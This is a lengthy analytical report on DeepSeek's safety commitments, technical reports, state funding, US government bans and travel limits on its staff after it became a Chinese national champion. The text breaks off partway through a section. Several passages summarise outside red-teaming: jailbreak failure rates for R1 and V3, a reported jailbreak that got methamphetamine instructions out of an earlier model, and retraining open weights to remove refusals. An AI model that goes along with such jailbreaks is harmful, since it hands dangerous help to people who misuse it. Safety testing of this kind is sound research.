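# DeepSeek's safety practice since it became a Chinese national champion

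## How DeepSeek became a national champion

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It builds large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and is best known for releasing them for free. Its models are "open-weight", which means that anyone can download their trained parameters (the "weights"), run them on their own machines and modify them. DeepSeek cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

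DeepSeek became famous outside China in January 2025, when it released its R1 model. Four weeks later, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was in the audience in Beijing when Xi Jinping addressed the country's leading private entrepreneurs. Observers have since described DeepSeek as a national champion, meaning a company that a government treats as a source of national strength and therefore supports, protects and controls.

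That history makes DeepSeek a test case for whether a company stays open about AI's dangers once a state embraces it. Developers of the most capable models publish some of what they know about those dangers, and some of their employees voice worries in public. Whether either practice survives depends on what the state's embrace involved and when each part of it began.

### From hedge fund to laboratory

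Liang was born in 1985 in Guangdong province and studied engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. In 2015 he co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which trades using mathematical models. From 2021 he bought Nvidia processors in bulk for a side project in AI, reportedly 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted their sale to China. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a research arm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. High-Flyer spun off the research arm as DeepSeek that July. Reuters' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025) quotes Liang as saying in July 2024, "Our goal is still to go for AGI."

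DeepSeek is small for its reputation, with about 400 staff in 2026 by one outside estimate, many of them hired straight from university. Until that year, High-Flyer provided all its funding. Venture capitalists had shown little interest at the start because they doubted they could sell their shares at a profit soon enough, so DeepSeek entered 2025 with no outside shareholders, private or public.

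Its main releases since the end of 2024 are these:

| Date | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | General chat model, the base for R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | Reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers; an update followed on 28 May |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with both a "thinking" and a direct mode; an update, V3.1-Terminus, followed on 22 September |
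| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Experimental version with a cheaper way of processing long texts |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | Full release, with a variant specialised in reasoning |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Pro and V4-Flash (preview) | 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters; full versions on 31 July (Flash) and 13 August (Pro) |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | New architecture that handles images as well as text; an update followed on 17 October |

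DeepSeek has published the weights of all these models. Since R1, it has mostly used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter a model, including commercially, with almost no conditions.

### Two meetings in four weeks

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a symposium in Beijing chaired by Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government. Li was collecting opinions on the draft Government Work Report, the annual statement of what the government has done and plans to do. Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025) lists the guests as experts, entrepreneurs and people from education, science, culture, health and sport. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025), on the Hangzhou government's English-language site eHangzhou, includes a picture from state television of Liang speaking there about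 the AI industry.

Liang must have been invited to the premier's symposium before R1 was out, and Nvidia's shares did not crash until 27 January, a week after the symposium. Wall Street's alarm over R1 therefore cannot have been what brought DeepSeek to Beijing's attention. The invitation was also rare. Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan at Symposium* reported that when the head of MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, attended the premier's symposium in January 2026, he was only the second representative of an AI company to do so, after Liang.

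The second meeting, on 17 February 2025, was much grander. It was Xi's first symposium on private enterprise since 2018. Many analysts saw it as the symbolic end of the crackdown on technology companies that had begun in 2020, when officials stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, counts thirty-one invited entrepreneurs. Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) lists the six who spoke: the heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming group New Hope, Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree, and Xiaomi.

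Liang was not among them, and neither his name nor DeepSeek's appears anywhere in Xinhua's long account. The evidence that he attended is official footage, in which CGTN (2025), the state's English-language broadcaster, identified him alongside better-known figures such as Jack Ma of Alibaba and Pony Ma of Tencent. It was his first public appearance since DeepSeek's breakthrough, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China's Xinhua News Agency Reports Attendance at Symposium... No Specific Details Provided*. Liang therefore "met Xi" in the sense that he was one of about thirty guests in the room. Nothing in these accounts suggests a private conversation, let alone instructions for DeepSeek.

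Xi's publicly reported remarks to everyone present took the form of a bargain. He promised private firms equal access to what they need for production, help with financing difficulties, payment of what public bodies owed them, and action against arbitrary fines and inspections. In return, Xinhua reports, they should love and serve the country, do business honestly and within the law, and contribute more to scientific innovation. They should also strengthen internal supervision, improve "risk prevention mechanisms", and refine how they use, manage and protect labour, talent, knowledge, technology, capital and data.

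The phrase "risk prevention" appears in a passage on corporate governance and shareholder conduct, and the account doesn't mention artificial intelligence or its dangers. The request to protect talent and technology fits better with the travel limits that the press soon reported for DeepSeek's staff, but Xi addressed it equally to a producer of animal feed. RIETI reads Liang's attendance as proof that the government had placed AI at the core of its national strategy. That may well be right, but his place at the meeting is weak evidence of what anyone expected of DeepSeek in particular.

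### What support followed

Public-sector adoption began before the symposium. Expansión's *Las empresas chinas detallan el uso de la IA* (2025) reported that in early February 2025, China's industry ministry said the country's three largest telecom carriers, all state-owned, were working with DeepSeek's open model. This claim is well supported because the ministry itself announced it. Press reports also describe non-combat uses in the armed forces since March 2025, for instance in military hospitals and the paramilitary People's Armed Police. But adoption is weaker evidence about the company than it seems, because a carrier or a hospital can download an open-weight model and run it without asking DeepSeek. Many private firms, including BYD, Baidu and Tencent, also adopted the model around the time of the ministry's announcement.

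The evidence on DeepSeek's chips is mixed. V4 runs on processors from Huawei, the company that best embodies China's push for technological self-reliance, and press reports from September 2026 say DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 Huawei chips. This alignment is what one would expect of a national champion, but it is not established whether officials arranged it or gave DeepSeek priority over other buyers. In December 2025, the American technology news site The Information reported, citing six unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was training its next model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. According to Rambler's *DeepSeek заподозрили в использовании запрещенных чипов Nvidia Blackwell*, which relayed the report, servers went first to data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally ship them, and intermediaries then took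 them apart and sent the pieces on. If this is true, state favour had not yet secured DeepSeek enough domestic hardware of the quality it wanted.

State money came more than a year after the symposium, and Liang seems to have sought outside investment himself. Rivals were hiring away his researchers, and he wanted to offer his researchers shares, which required a valuation of the company. He also needed computing capacity. In early April 2026, DeepSeek was reportedly discussing raising $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. By 6 May, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026), the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, was negotiating to lead a round at a valuation of about $45 billion. Ten days later, Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) named a different lead investor,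 the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state-backed fund of $8.8 billion, with the Big Fund investing alongside it. According to Exame, companies in the Big Fund's portfolio have tended to gain customers close to the state, regulatory protection and an unspoken strategic status.

The round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), of which Liang himself reportedly put in 20 billion. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year lock-up. The exception was the state-backed AI fund, which bought its stake directly and kept its voting rights. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* (2026) cites The Information for this, and DeepSeek has never announced the round.

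The price is better documented. Reuters' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026) reported that two listed Chinese companies had to disclose small indirect stakes to their stock exchanges. In one case, a fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan. In the other, 750 million yuan bought roughly 0.21%, which implies about 357 billion. So the round did take place, and at about the reported price. The filings do not show what the state fund holds or what it can do with its votes.

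A second funding round in October 2026 raised about 100 billion yuan, twice the original target, and many of the investors had state backing, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026), which relied on two unnamed people. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, based on details its reporters obtained, also reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions invested. The largest backers in the press accounts are two companies, Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Liang's stake fell from about 82% in June to 67% in November, which still gives him control by a wide margin, so the state could not steer DeepSeek by outvoting him.

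All this capital could lead DeepSeek to disclose more. As a private company, it has no routine duty to disclose anything, but it is now preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, where it would have to publish a prospectus and regular reports.

### American allegations and Beijing's defence

The United States government began treating DeepSeek as an arm of Chinese power before the Chinese state owned any of it. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that the company had aided China's military and evaded American export controls. In December nine Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its list of firms that allegedly assist the Chinese armed forces (Republic World, *US Lawmakers Urge Pentagon To Add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to List of Firms*, 2025). Congress also ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices.

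The military claim remains an allegation by one unnamed official. Soldiers' use of a free chatbot in hospitals would not prove it, because anyone, including the US Army, can download the same chatbot.

The civilian side of the US government acted on different grounds. A Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July 2026 and made public on 19 October, requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any third-party tools built on its models. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the department was concerned about data and software security because DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to private infrastructure, and researchers have found serious vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. The department describes DeepSeek as a privately owned company.

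China's commerce and foreign ministries responded within a day. The commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke the order and promised to "take all necessary measures", according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "overstretching" the concept of national security. Neither statement addressed the military claim. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the Associated Press, according to the AP report that Boston 25 News published as *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. The same report says Beijing had proposed limits on exports of certain advanced AI models a week earlier.

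### "National champion" and "national treasure"

The term "national champion" comes from the study of industrial policy. No Chinese law defines it, and no ministry keeps a register of national champions. In China the term long suggested a state-owned enterprise. In an article on Xi's symposium, the state magazine Beijing Review said that giving private firms a leading part in national strategy broke with the traditional view that state-owned companies were the natural leaders in strategic industries.

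DeepSeek came to be described as a national champion over time. The day after the symposium, Gordon's (2025) *Fortune* article *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* listed Huawei, BYD, Xiaomi and CATL among the guests who were "National champions", and DeepSeek and Unitree among the "Up-and-comers". By June 2026, when DeepSeek's first funding round closed, Levi Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, called the company "China's AI champion" in a headline for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES.

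"National treasure" is a warmer phrase, and its origin is harder to trace. It does not appear in Xinhua's account of the symposium. In English it seems to have spread through press reports in March 2025 about travel limits for DeepSeek's staff, but it is unclear who first applied it to the company. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of official thinking, since it may reflect how journalists believe Beijing sees DeepSeek rather than anything Beijing has said.

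### Four ways the embrace could matter for safety

Developers of advanced AI models use fairly standard terms for their safety work. In a pre-deployment evaluation, a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before releasing it. The chief concern is frontier risk, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, or loss of human control. In its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek uses "systemic risk" as a synonym. The developer reports the test results in a system card, published with the model. Some developers also publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out the risks they test for and the results that would stop a release. A red line is a level of risk that a developer or government says must not be crossed.

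Open weights complicate the testing because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters in DeepSeek's online service. A guardrail-free evaluation tests the model without those filters. Testers also try jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse.

State backing could bear on all this in at least four ways.

National champion status could make DeepSeek more secretive, because a government that regards a laboratory as a strategic asset has reason to guard what its staff know. If so, DeepSeek's technical reports should contain less detail after February 2025, its researchers should attend foreign conferences less often, and it should stop publishing details of how it trains its models as well as how dangerous they are. The last prediction is the most useful test. If DeepSeek still describes its architectures at length and leaves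 out only the danger tests, general secrecy is a poor explanation, which raises the question of whether it ran the tests at all.

Or the government could press for more safety work. A national champion's failures embarrass the government that backs it, and the state has reportedly had a shareholder's vote since June 2026. Under this pressure, DeepSeek should test more, borrow its categories from Chinese official frameworks, and publish soon after those frameworks appear. But a company can report to a regulator without telling the public, so a lack of public reports fits this hypothesis as well as it fits secrecy. Outside tests help distinguish the two, because effective pressure should produce models that refuse more dangerous requests and resist more jailbreaks, whatever DeepSeek publishes.

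A third possibility is that DeepSeek has less need to answer outside critics. It has customers and capital at home and two ministries to defend it abroad, so a bad test result from a foreign institute does it little harm. If this explanation is right, DeepSeek would be expected to leave published findings unanswered and to release version after version with the same weaknesses. Its silence towards journalists should count for very little, because it did not announce good news either, including a funding round that made it one of the most valuable start-ups in the world. However, DeepSeek has paying customers in the United States and elsewhere, which gives it a commercial reason to care about its reputation there.

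The last possibility is that becoming a national champion had no effect on DeepSeek's safety practice, and that growth and stronger models explain any changes. In under two years DeepSeek went from a hedge fund's research project to a company worth tens of billions of dollars with a stock-market listing in prospect. Any firm that grows this way hires lawyers, and any developer whose models become useful for cyberattacks has more to test and withhold. If so, changes in safety practice should follow the models' capabilities rather than political events, and other laboratories should make similar changes at a similar stage even if they did not attend Xi's symposium. The comparison is imperfect because the state also courts DeepSeek's rivals, including MiniMax, which was invited to meet the premier.

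More than one of these can be true at once, and the timing of events makes them harder to separate. Political attention came in January and February 2025, state capital in June 2026, and the ministries' public defence in October 2026. Political attention could have contributed to a change in DeepSeek's conduct in the autumn of 2025, but state shareholders could not, because the company had none yet. Any comparison of its conduct over time also needs a starting point from before February 2025. The clearest is the AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance of China.

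## What DeepSeek promised and published before the meeting with Xi

In the weeks before Xi's symposium, DeepSeek signed one safety pledge and published technical reports on V3 and R1. These documents are the best evidence of what the company had agreed to do about risk and what it told the public.

### The pledge of December 2024

DeepSeek signed the AI Safety Commitments of the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), a set of six promises, along with companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The English text lists "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research", apparently a literal translation of DeepSeek's Chinese name. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) confirms that DeepSeek signed. The article was written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

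Singer believes that the Chinese text drew directly on a set of commitments made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, because the promises are similar and the wording is sometimes identical. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen companies, of which only Zhipu was Chinese. Zhipu later signed the Chinese pledge too. The two texts compare as follows:

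| Subject | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety organisation | Name a leader responsible for AI safety and set up specialist teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources |
| Testing | Red-team models before release or update; give priority to reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Red-team for "severe and novel threats", inside and outside the company; assess risks before deployment |
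| Data | Guard against sabotage of training data; encrypt operational data | No separate commitment |
| Infrastructure | Run regular penetration tests; prepare for security incidents | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures, capabilities and limits; inform the public of potential risks | Publish a safety framework by the next summit; report capabilities and limits; explain what part outsiders play in assessing risk |
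| Research | Study bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots; share the findings | Give priority to research on societal risks |
| Red lines | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" | Set thresholds for intolerable risk; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above them |

The two sets of promises are close on safety organisation but less so on testing. Both groups of companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But the Chinese text gives priority to checking whether a large model reasons well and performs reliably in settings such as a hospital or a bank. A laboratory could do all of that without testing whether its model helps someone make a pathogen. The Seoul text directs testers towards severe threats, though it does not name particular weapons either.

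The Chinese commitments differ most from the Seoul ones in what happens after a bad result. The Seoul signatories promised to decide in advance how much risk was too much, and to hold back a model if they could not bring its risks below that level. The nearest Chinese equivalents, the "realistic safety risk baselines", carry no consequence if crossed. Singer conjectures that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show that it would not overregulate AI. The alliance added a commitment on frontier risks in an expanded version of the commitments in July 2025.

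The Chinese text suits DeepSeek better in one respect. It calls for "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", though it does not define "appropriate". The Seoul promise to guard unreleased weights means little for a company that publishes its weights.

The Chinese pledge also had no deadline, while the Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. It is therefore hard to argue that DeepSeek broke the pledge with R1's report, which it published only weeks after signing.

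The state had some influence over the pledge. Singer describes the alliance as a consortium guided by the industry ministry, and a think tank under the same ministry announced the commitments. Recommendations and a voluntary pledge from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. DeepSeek therefore had some reason to treat the pledge as a sign of future regulation even before its founder met the premier or Xi.

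In February 2025, ten days before the symposium, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that 01.AI, another signatory of the Chinese pledge, had also joined the Seoul list. There is no sign that DeepSeek joined. Singer says the Seoul organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, but he does not name the companies.

### What the V3 report contains

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes in detail how DeepSeek built the model, including the number of layers, the learning rate at each stage of training, the amount of text (14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments) and the computing time. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training at $5.6 million, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments.

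The V3 paper has a few sentences on safety. To train V3 on open-ended questions, DeepSeek used constitutional AI, a method from the American laboratory Anthropic in which a model judges answers against written principles and those judgements steer its training. V3's own votes on answers served as the feedback. DeepSeek reported that this greatly improved V3's performance in "subjective evaluations", but it did not publish the principles, so readers cannot tell whether they covered dangerous requests or only tone and helpfulness.

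One table has a "Safety" column, in which V3 scores 87.0 and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o score between 86.2 and 88.1. These scores come from RewardBench, which tests how well a model judges answers it is given. They suggest that V3 could recognise a safe answer about as well as GPT-4o could, but they don't measure how safe V3's own answers were.

The report gives the finished model's scores on about twenty benchmarks in general knowledge, reading, coding, mathematics and Chinese. None of them measures how often V3 refuses harmful requests or withstands jailbreaks, or whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The two limitations DeepSeek acknowledged were that V3 needs a lot of hardware to run efficiently and that it could be faster.

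DeepSeek's cost figures show that 5,000 of the 2.788 million hours of processor time, about 0.2%, went on post-training, the last stage, which shapes how the model answers and includes any safety training. This is only weak evidence of DeepSeek's priorities, because writing good safety examples takes people's work rather than processor time.

### What the original R1 report contains

R1's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), covers safety training in more detail. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, the last of which was meant to make it more helpful and harmless as well as better at reasoning. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each receives a score. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it less likely. For general questions, the scores came from reward models, separate models trained to predict human preferences.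 Helpfulness scores were based only on R1's final summary, while harmlessness scores also covered its reasoning, which matters because R1 shows its reasoning to users.

DeepSeek did not define harm or give the number of prompts it used for this. The only effect of safety training that it measured was a lower score on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. R1 got 63.7% right, compared with 68.0% for V3. DeepSeek attributed the drop to R1 refusing some questions after "safety RL" (reinforcement learning, the scoring process just described) and estimated that R1 would otherwise have scored above 70%. It gave no examples of the refused questions. Because the test covers general knowledge, they seem more likely to have been about politically sensitive subjects than weapons, so "safety" here may partly mean censorship.

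DeepSeek also released seven models that never went through the harmlessness stage. One was R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1, which earned rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. DeepSeek made the other six, which were smaller, by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Any caution these six had must have come from the original models or the examples. DeepSeek's report contains no safety tests for the seven models or for R1.

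The list of future work covers function calling, mixed languages, sensitivity to prompt wording and software engineering, but not misuse. Yet DeepSeek was candid about other failures, describing two training methods that had not worked and explaining why. It also listed its contributors by name and marked those who had left the company.

DeepSeek presented R1 as a match for OpenAI's o1 in reasoning. Singer notes that o1 had a "medium" rating for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If R1 was as capable, it needed the same examination for dangerous capabilities, but DeepSeek published none until September 2025, when a safety report accompanied the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper.

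DeepSeek may have tested both models in private. The December pledge required testing before release but did not clearly require companies to publish the results. It did call on them to inform the public about potential risks, in model documentation, service agreements or elsewhere. The two technical reports cover the models' capabilities well and their limitations partially, but they do not describe the risks to the public.

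### An early outside test

Singer mentions that a DeepSeek model from before R1 was easy to jailbreak and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. This anecdote shows that the model could fail this way, but not how often it did.

A much larger test came from Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*. They wrote 3,100 test cases, in Chinese and English, and ran them on R1 and V3. Two other language models, GPT-4o and a version of Qwen, judged whether each answer was unsafe, and people checked a sample. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers:

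| Category | R1, Chinese | R1, English | V3, Chinese | V3, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of core socialist values | 14.8 | 59.5 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Discrimination | 27.3 | 54.3 | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Business misconduct | 28.0 | 69.0 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Infringement of rights | 19.7 | 66.1 | 6.1 | 9.4 |

Averaged across the categories, R1 answered unsafely in about 22% of cases in Chinese and 62% in English. V3's averages were about 9% and 13%. Ying and colleagues conclude that both models did worse in English in every category, but their figures show a small exception for V3 on business misconduct. R1 accounts for nearly all of the gap between the languages. One plausible reason is that DeepSeek focused R1's safety training on Chinese.

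The researchers then added jailbreaks to part of the test, and people checked every answer from R1 and V3. V3 failed 95% to 100% of the time in most categories, and R1 typically failed 80% to 95%. Ying and colleagues argue that R1's visible reasoning makes it easier to exploit. The jailbreak results don't fit that argument well, because V3 has no visible reasoning and failed more often than R1.

Other Chinese models show that these results were neither unique to DeepSeek nor inevitable. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, failed more than 85% of the time in nine of the ten jailbreak categories. Tencent's Hunyuan failed only 1.9% of the time on average, though filters around Tencent's online service may have helped. Ying and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek neglected safety in its low-cost training. DeepSeek used little computing time for V3's post-training, which is consistent with that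 idea but doesn't prove it.

This test is little help in judging frontier risk because none of its categories covers biological weapons or hacking. The researchers based their questions on a Chinese official standard for AI services, and the category on socialist values includes subversion of the regime. Some answers that count as failures in that category would be ordinary political speech outside China.

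DeepSeek's new political standing did not prevent Chinese researchers from publishing this unflattering study of its models. The results were posted on 19 March 2025, a month after Xi's symposium. The researchers came from Chinese universities, a university in Singapore and the AI security laboratory of 360, a Chinese security company that had signed the same pledge as DeepSeek.

### What such tests can show about open weights

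A refusal test measures how a model behaves as its developer released it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further until it stops refusing, so a low failure rate would be weak evidence that the model is safe from malicious use. A high failure rate is more informative because it means that even people without the skill to retrain the model can get harmful answers from it.

A model that agrees to explain how to make a weapon may still get the chemistry wrong. To find out how much damage such answers could do, testers have to measure whether the model gives a non-expert real help beyond what a search engine offers, preferably with its refusals removed. If testers find a serious danger in a closed model, its developer can withdraw it or add filters. With R1 they could only warn people, because copies were already on other people's machines. The promise to test before release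 was therefore the most important part of the December pledge for DeepSeek, but readers can't tell from its reports whether the company kept it.

### How far the embrace can explain later silence

DeepSeek published its weights, much of its training method, its failed experiments and the names of its staff, so general secrecy does not explain its early silence about danger. More likely, it did little testing for dangerous capabilities or did not think the results belonged in a technical report.

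So if a DeepSeek report from after February 2025 lacks such tests, the state's embrace of DeepSeek cannot be the original cause. V3's report came out before any known meeting between Liang and China's leaders, and R1's came out on the day he met the premier. A shift towards secrecy would instead show up in what DeepSeek used to share freely. This baseline covers only two reports, and DeepSeek may have written more about safety with its models of early 2024. If it did, it stopped before the embrace, which would then be an even weaker explanation.

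In December 2024 DeepSeek promised more than it was then delivering. State support may have done harm in one way, by reducing the pressure on the company to keep those promises. DeepSeek's conduct a month later is too early to test this, and the months after the symposium are a fairer test because the company had had time to act.

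## Passport collection, travel approval and screening of investors

Within a month of Xi's symposium, reporters described new limits on where DeepSeek's researchers could travel and whom its leaders could meet. Such limits could affect safety work, because AI risk researchers share some of what they know in person, at conferences, summits and each other's laboratories.

Nearly everything known about the limits comes from three newsrooms: The Wall Street Journal, The Information and Bloomberg. All three relied on unnamed sources. Many other outlets repeated their reports, which adds no independent confirmation and introduced some errors. The original reports are these:

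| First publisher and date | Measure | Sources | People covered | Who imposed it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, 28 February 2025 | Warnings against travel to the US | People familiar with the matter | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers | Chinese officials, without a formal ban | None at first from the State Council Information Office or the White House |
| The Information, March 2025 | Limits on foreign travel at DeepSeek | Three people familiar with the company | Some research and development staff | Company executives | None quoted in later accounts |
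| The Information, March 2025 | Screening of investors before they meet DeepSeek's leaders | Two other people | Potential investors | Zhejiang provincial government | None quoted in later accounts |
| Bloomberg, 26 May 2026 | Official approval before any foreign trip | People familiar with the matter | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | Government agencies | None from the industry ministry, DeepSeek or Alibaba |
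| Bloomberg, 28 September 2026 | The same approval for relatives | Unnamed people | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Government agencies | None quoted in later accounts |

### Warnings about the United States

Eleven days after the symposium, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling the country's top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Reuters summary in the Taipei Times (2025). The authorities feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that another government might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations, which they believed had happened when Canada held a Huawei executive at Washington's request.

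The warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reports that the advice also covers American allies and is to visit only when absolutely necessary.

GZERO Media links the warnings to the symposium, where it says Xi urged the guests to keep a "sense of national duty". The order of events is consistent with that link, and Xi did ask companies to protect their talent and technology. But none of these accounts gives a date for the first warning, so officials may have started before the symposium. They also warned the whole industry in three technology hubs, so the warnings are weak evidence that DeepSeek received special treatment.

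### Who took the passports

The stronger evidence about DeepSeek itself comes from The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, in which three people familiar with the company said that executives had in recent weeks forbidden some staff who develop AI models from travelling abroad freely. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, summarised the article and added that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, was holding key employees' passports so that they could not leave the country without approval. It is not known how many people this affected, but The Decoder put DeepSeek's whole staff at about 130 at the time.

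Accounts disagree on who made the rule. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first blames the Chinese government, then attributes the confiscation to High-Flyer. The Decoder says it is unclear whether the company or the state was responsible. The Information's wording suggests the company was responsible, and Liang, who founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, presumably at least agreed. But officials in Zhejiang were warning AI leaders about travel during the same weeks, and DeepSeek's executives may have been acting on their advice.

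Whether Liang or officials initiated the rule hardly matters to an engineer without a passport, but it does matter when judging the effect of state support. If Liang acted alone to protect his company's methods, the rule reflects ordinary commercial secrecy, which a successful start-up might adopt under any government. If officials asked for it, it is among the earliest known harms to DeepSeek's staff from the company becoming a national champion. The published evidence cannot settle this, though the timing makes some official influence likely.

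In the same article, The Information's reporters wrote that DeepSeek's fame had earned it "a status akin to national treasure", which was their own description. NDTV and Firstpost, an Indian news site, turned this into a label that Xi's administration had given the company. Neither outlet cites an official statement that uses the phrase.

### March or December 2025

Some later accounts put the first restrictions at DeepSeek in December 2025. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent*, written for business users of AI, says High-Flyer began holding passports that month and attributes the date to Bloomberg. Elsewhere, it credits the information to Great Andhra, an Indian news site. The Bloomberg text published in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* does not mention December 2025 or passports at DeepSeek.

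The first restrictions cannot have begun in December, because *DeepSeek's "National Treasure" Status Leads to Travel Restrictions for Top Engineers* (Singh, 2025) had already described them on 17 March 2025. They probably began in February or early March, since The Information placed them "in recent weeks". High-Flyer may have collected more passports in December, but there is no solid evidence for that.

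The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* is similarly confusing about when the controls began. The May 2026 article says they started at DeepSeek "earlier this year", but it places the first passport collection in March, shortly after R1's release, which must mean March 2025.

The correct date matters because it puts the travel limits more than a year before the state had any vote in the company.

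### Investors and headhunters

The Information also reported that Zhejiang's government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. NDTV went further, reporting that the government plays a direct role in deciding who may invest. Screening lets officials turn an investor away early, but it is not the same as choosing shareholders. None of these reports gives the screening criteria or names a rejected investor.

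The Decoder wrote that the screening seemed intended to prevent data leaks and unauthorised acquisitions. The screening had little immediate effect on DeepSeek's ownership because the company was not known to be raising money. More than a year later, on 22 April 2026, The Information reported that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest, citing four people with knowledge of the talks.

The investors later identified in the press were mainly Chinese companies and state-backed funds, which could be the result of screening or of a national policy. The Next Web reported that in late April 2026, China's main economic planning agency and other authorities told leading AI companies to refuse American capital unless they had clearance. It named Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance as recipients of this instruction, but not DeepSeek.

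Foreign investors might have pressed DeepSeek to publish its safety tests, but excluding them probably made little difference, because Liang gave most investors in the June round no voting rights.

The evidence for the report about headhunters is much weaker. Noqta, a technology site, wrote in 2026 that Zhejiang's authorities had told recruiters to stop approaching DeepSeek's staff. The claim may also go back to The Information's article of March 2025, but NDTV and The Decoder left it out of their summaries of that article. If officials did give this instruction, it did not stop rivals, who were still hiring away DeepSeek's researchers in 2026.

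### From company rule to government approval

In the next major report, on 26 May 2026, Bloomberg said that government agencies had begun requiring people in advanced AI work to get approval before going abroad if the state considered them strategically important (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). This time the sources clearly said that the government was imposing the rule.

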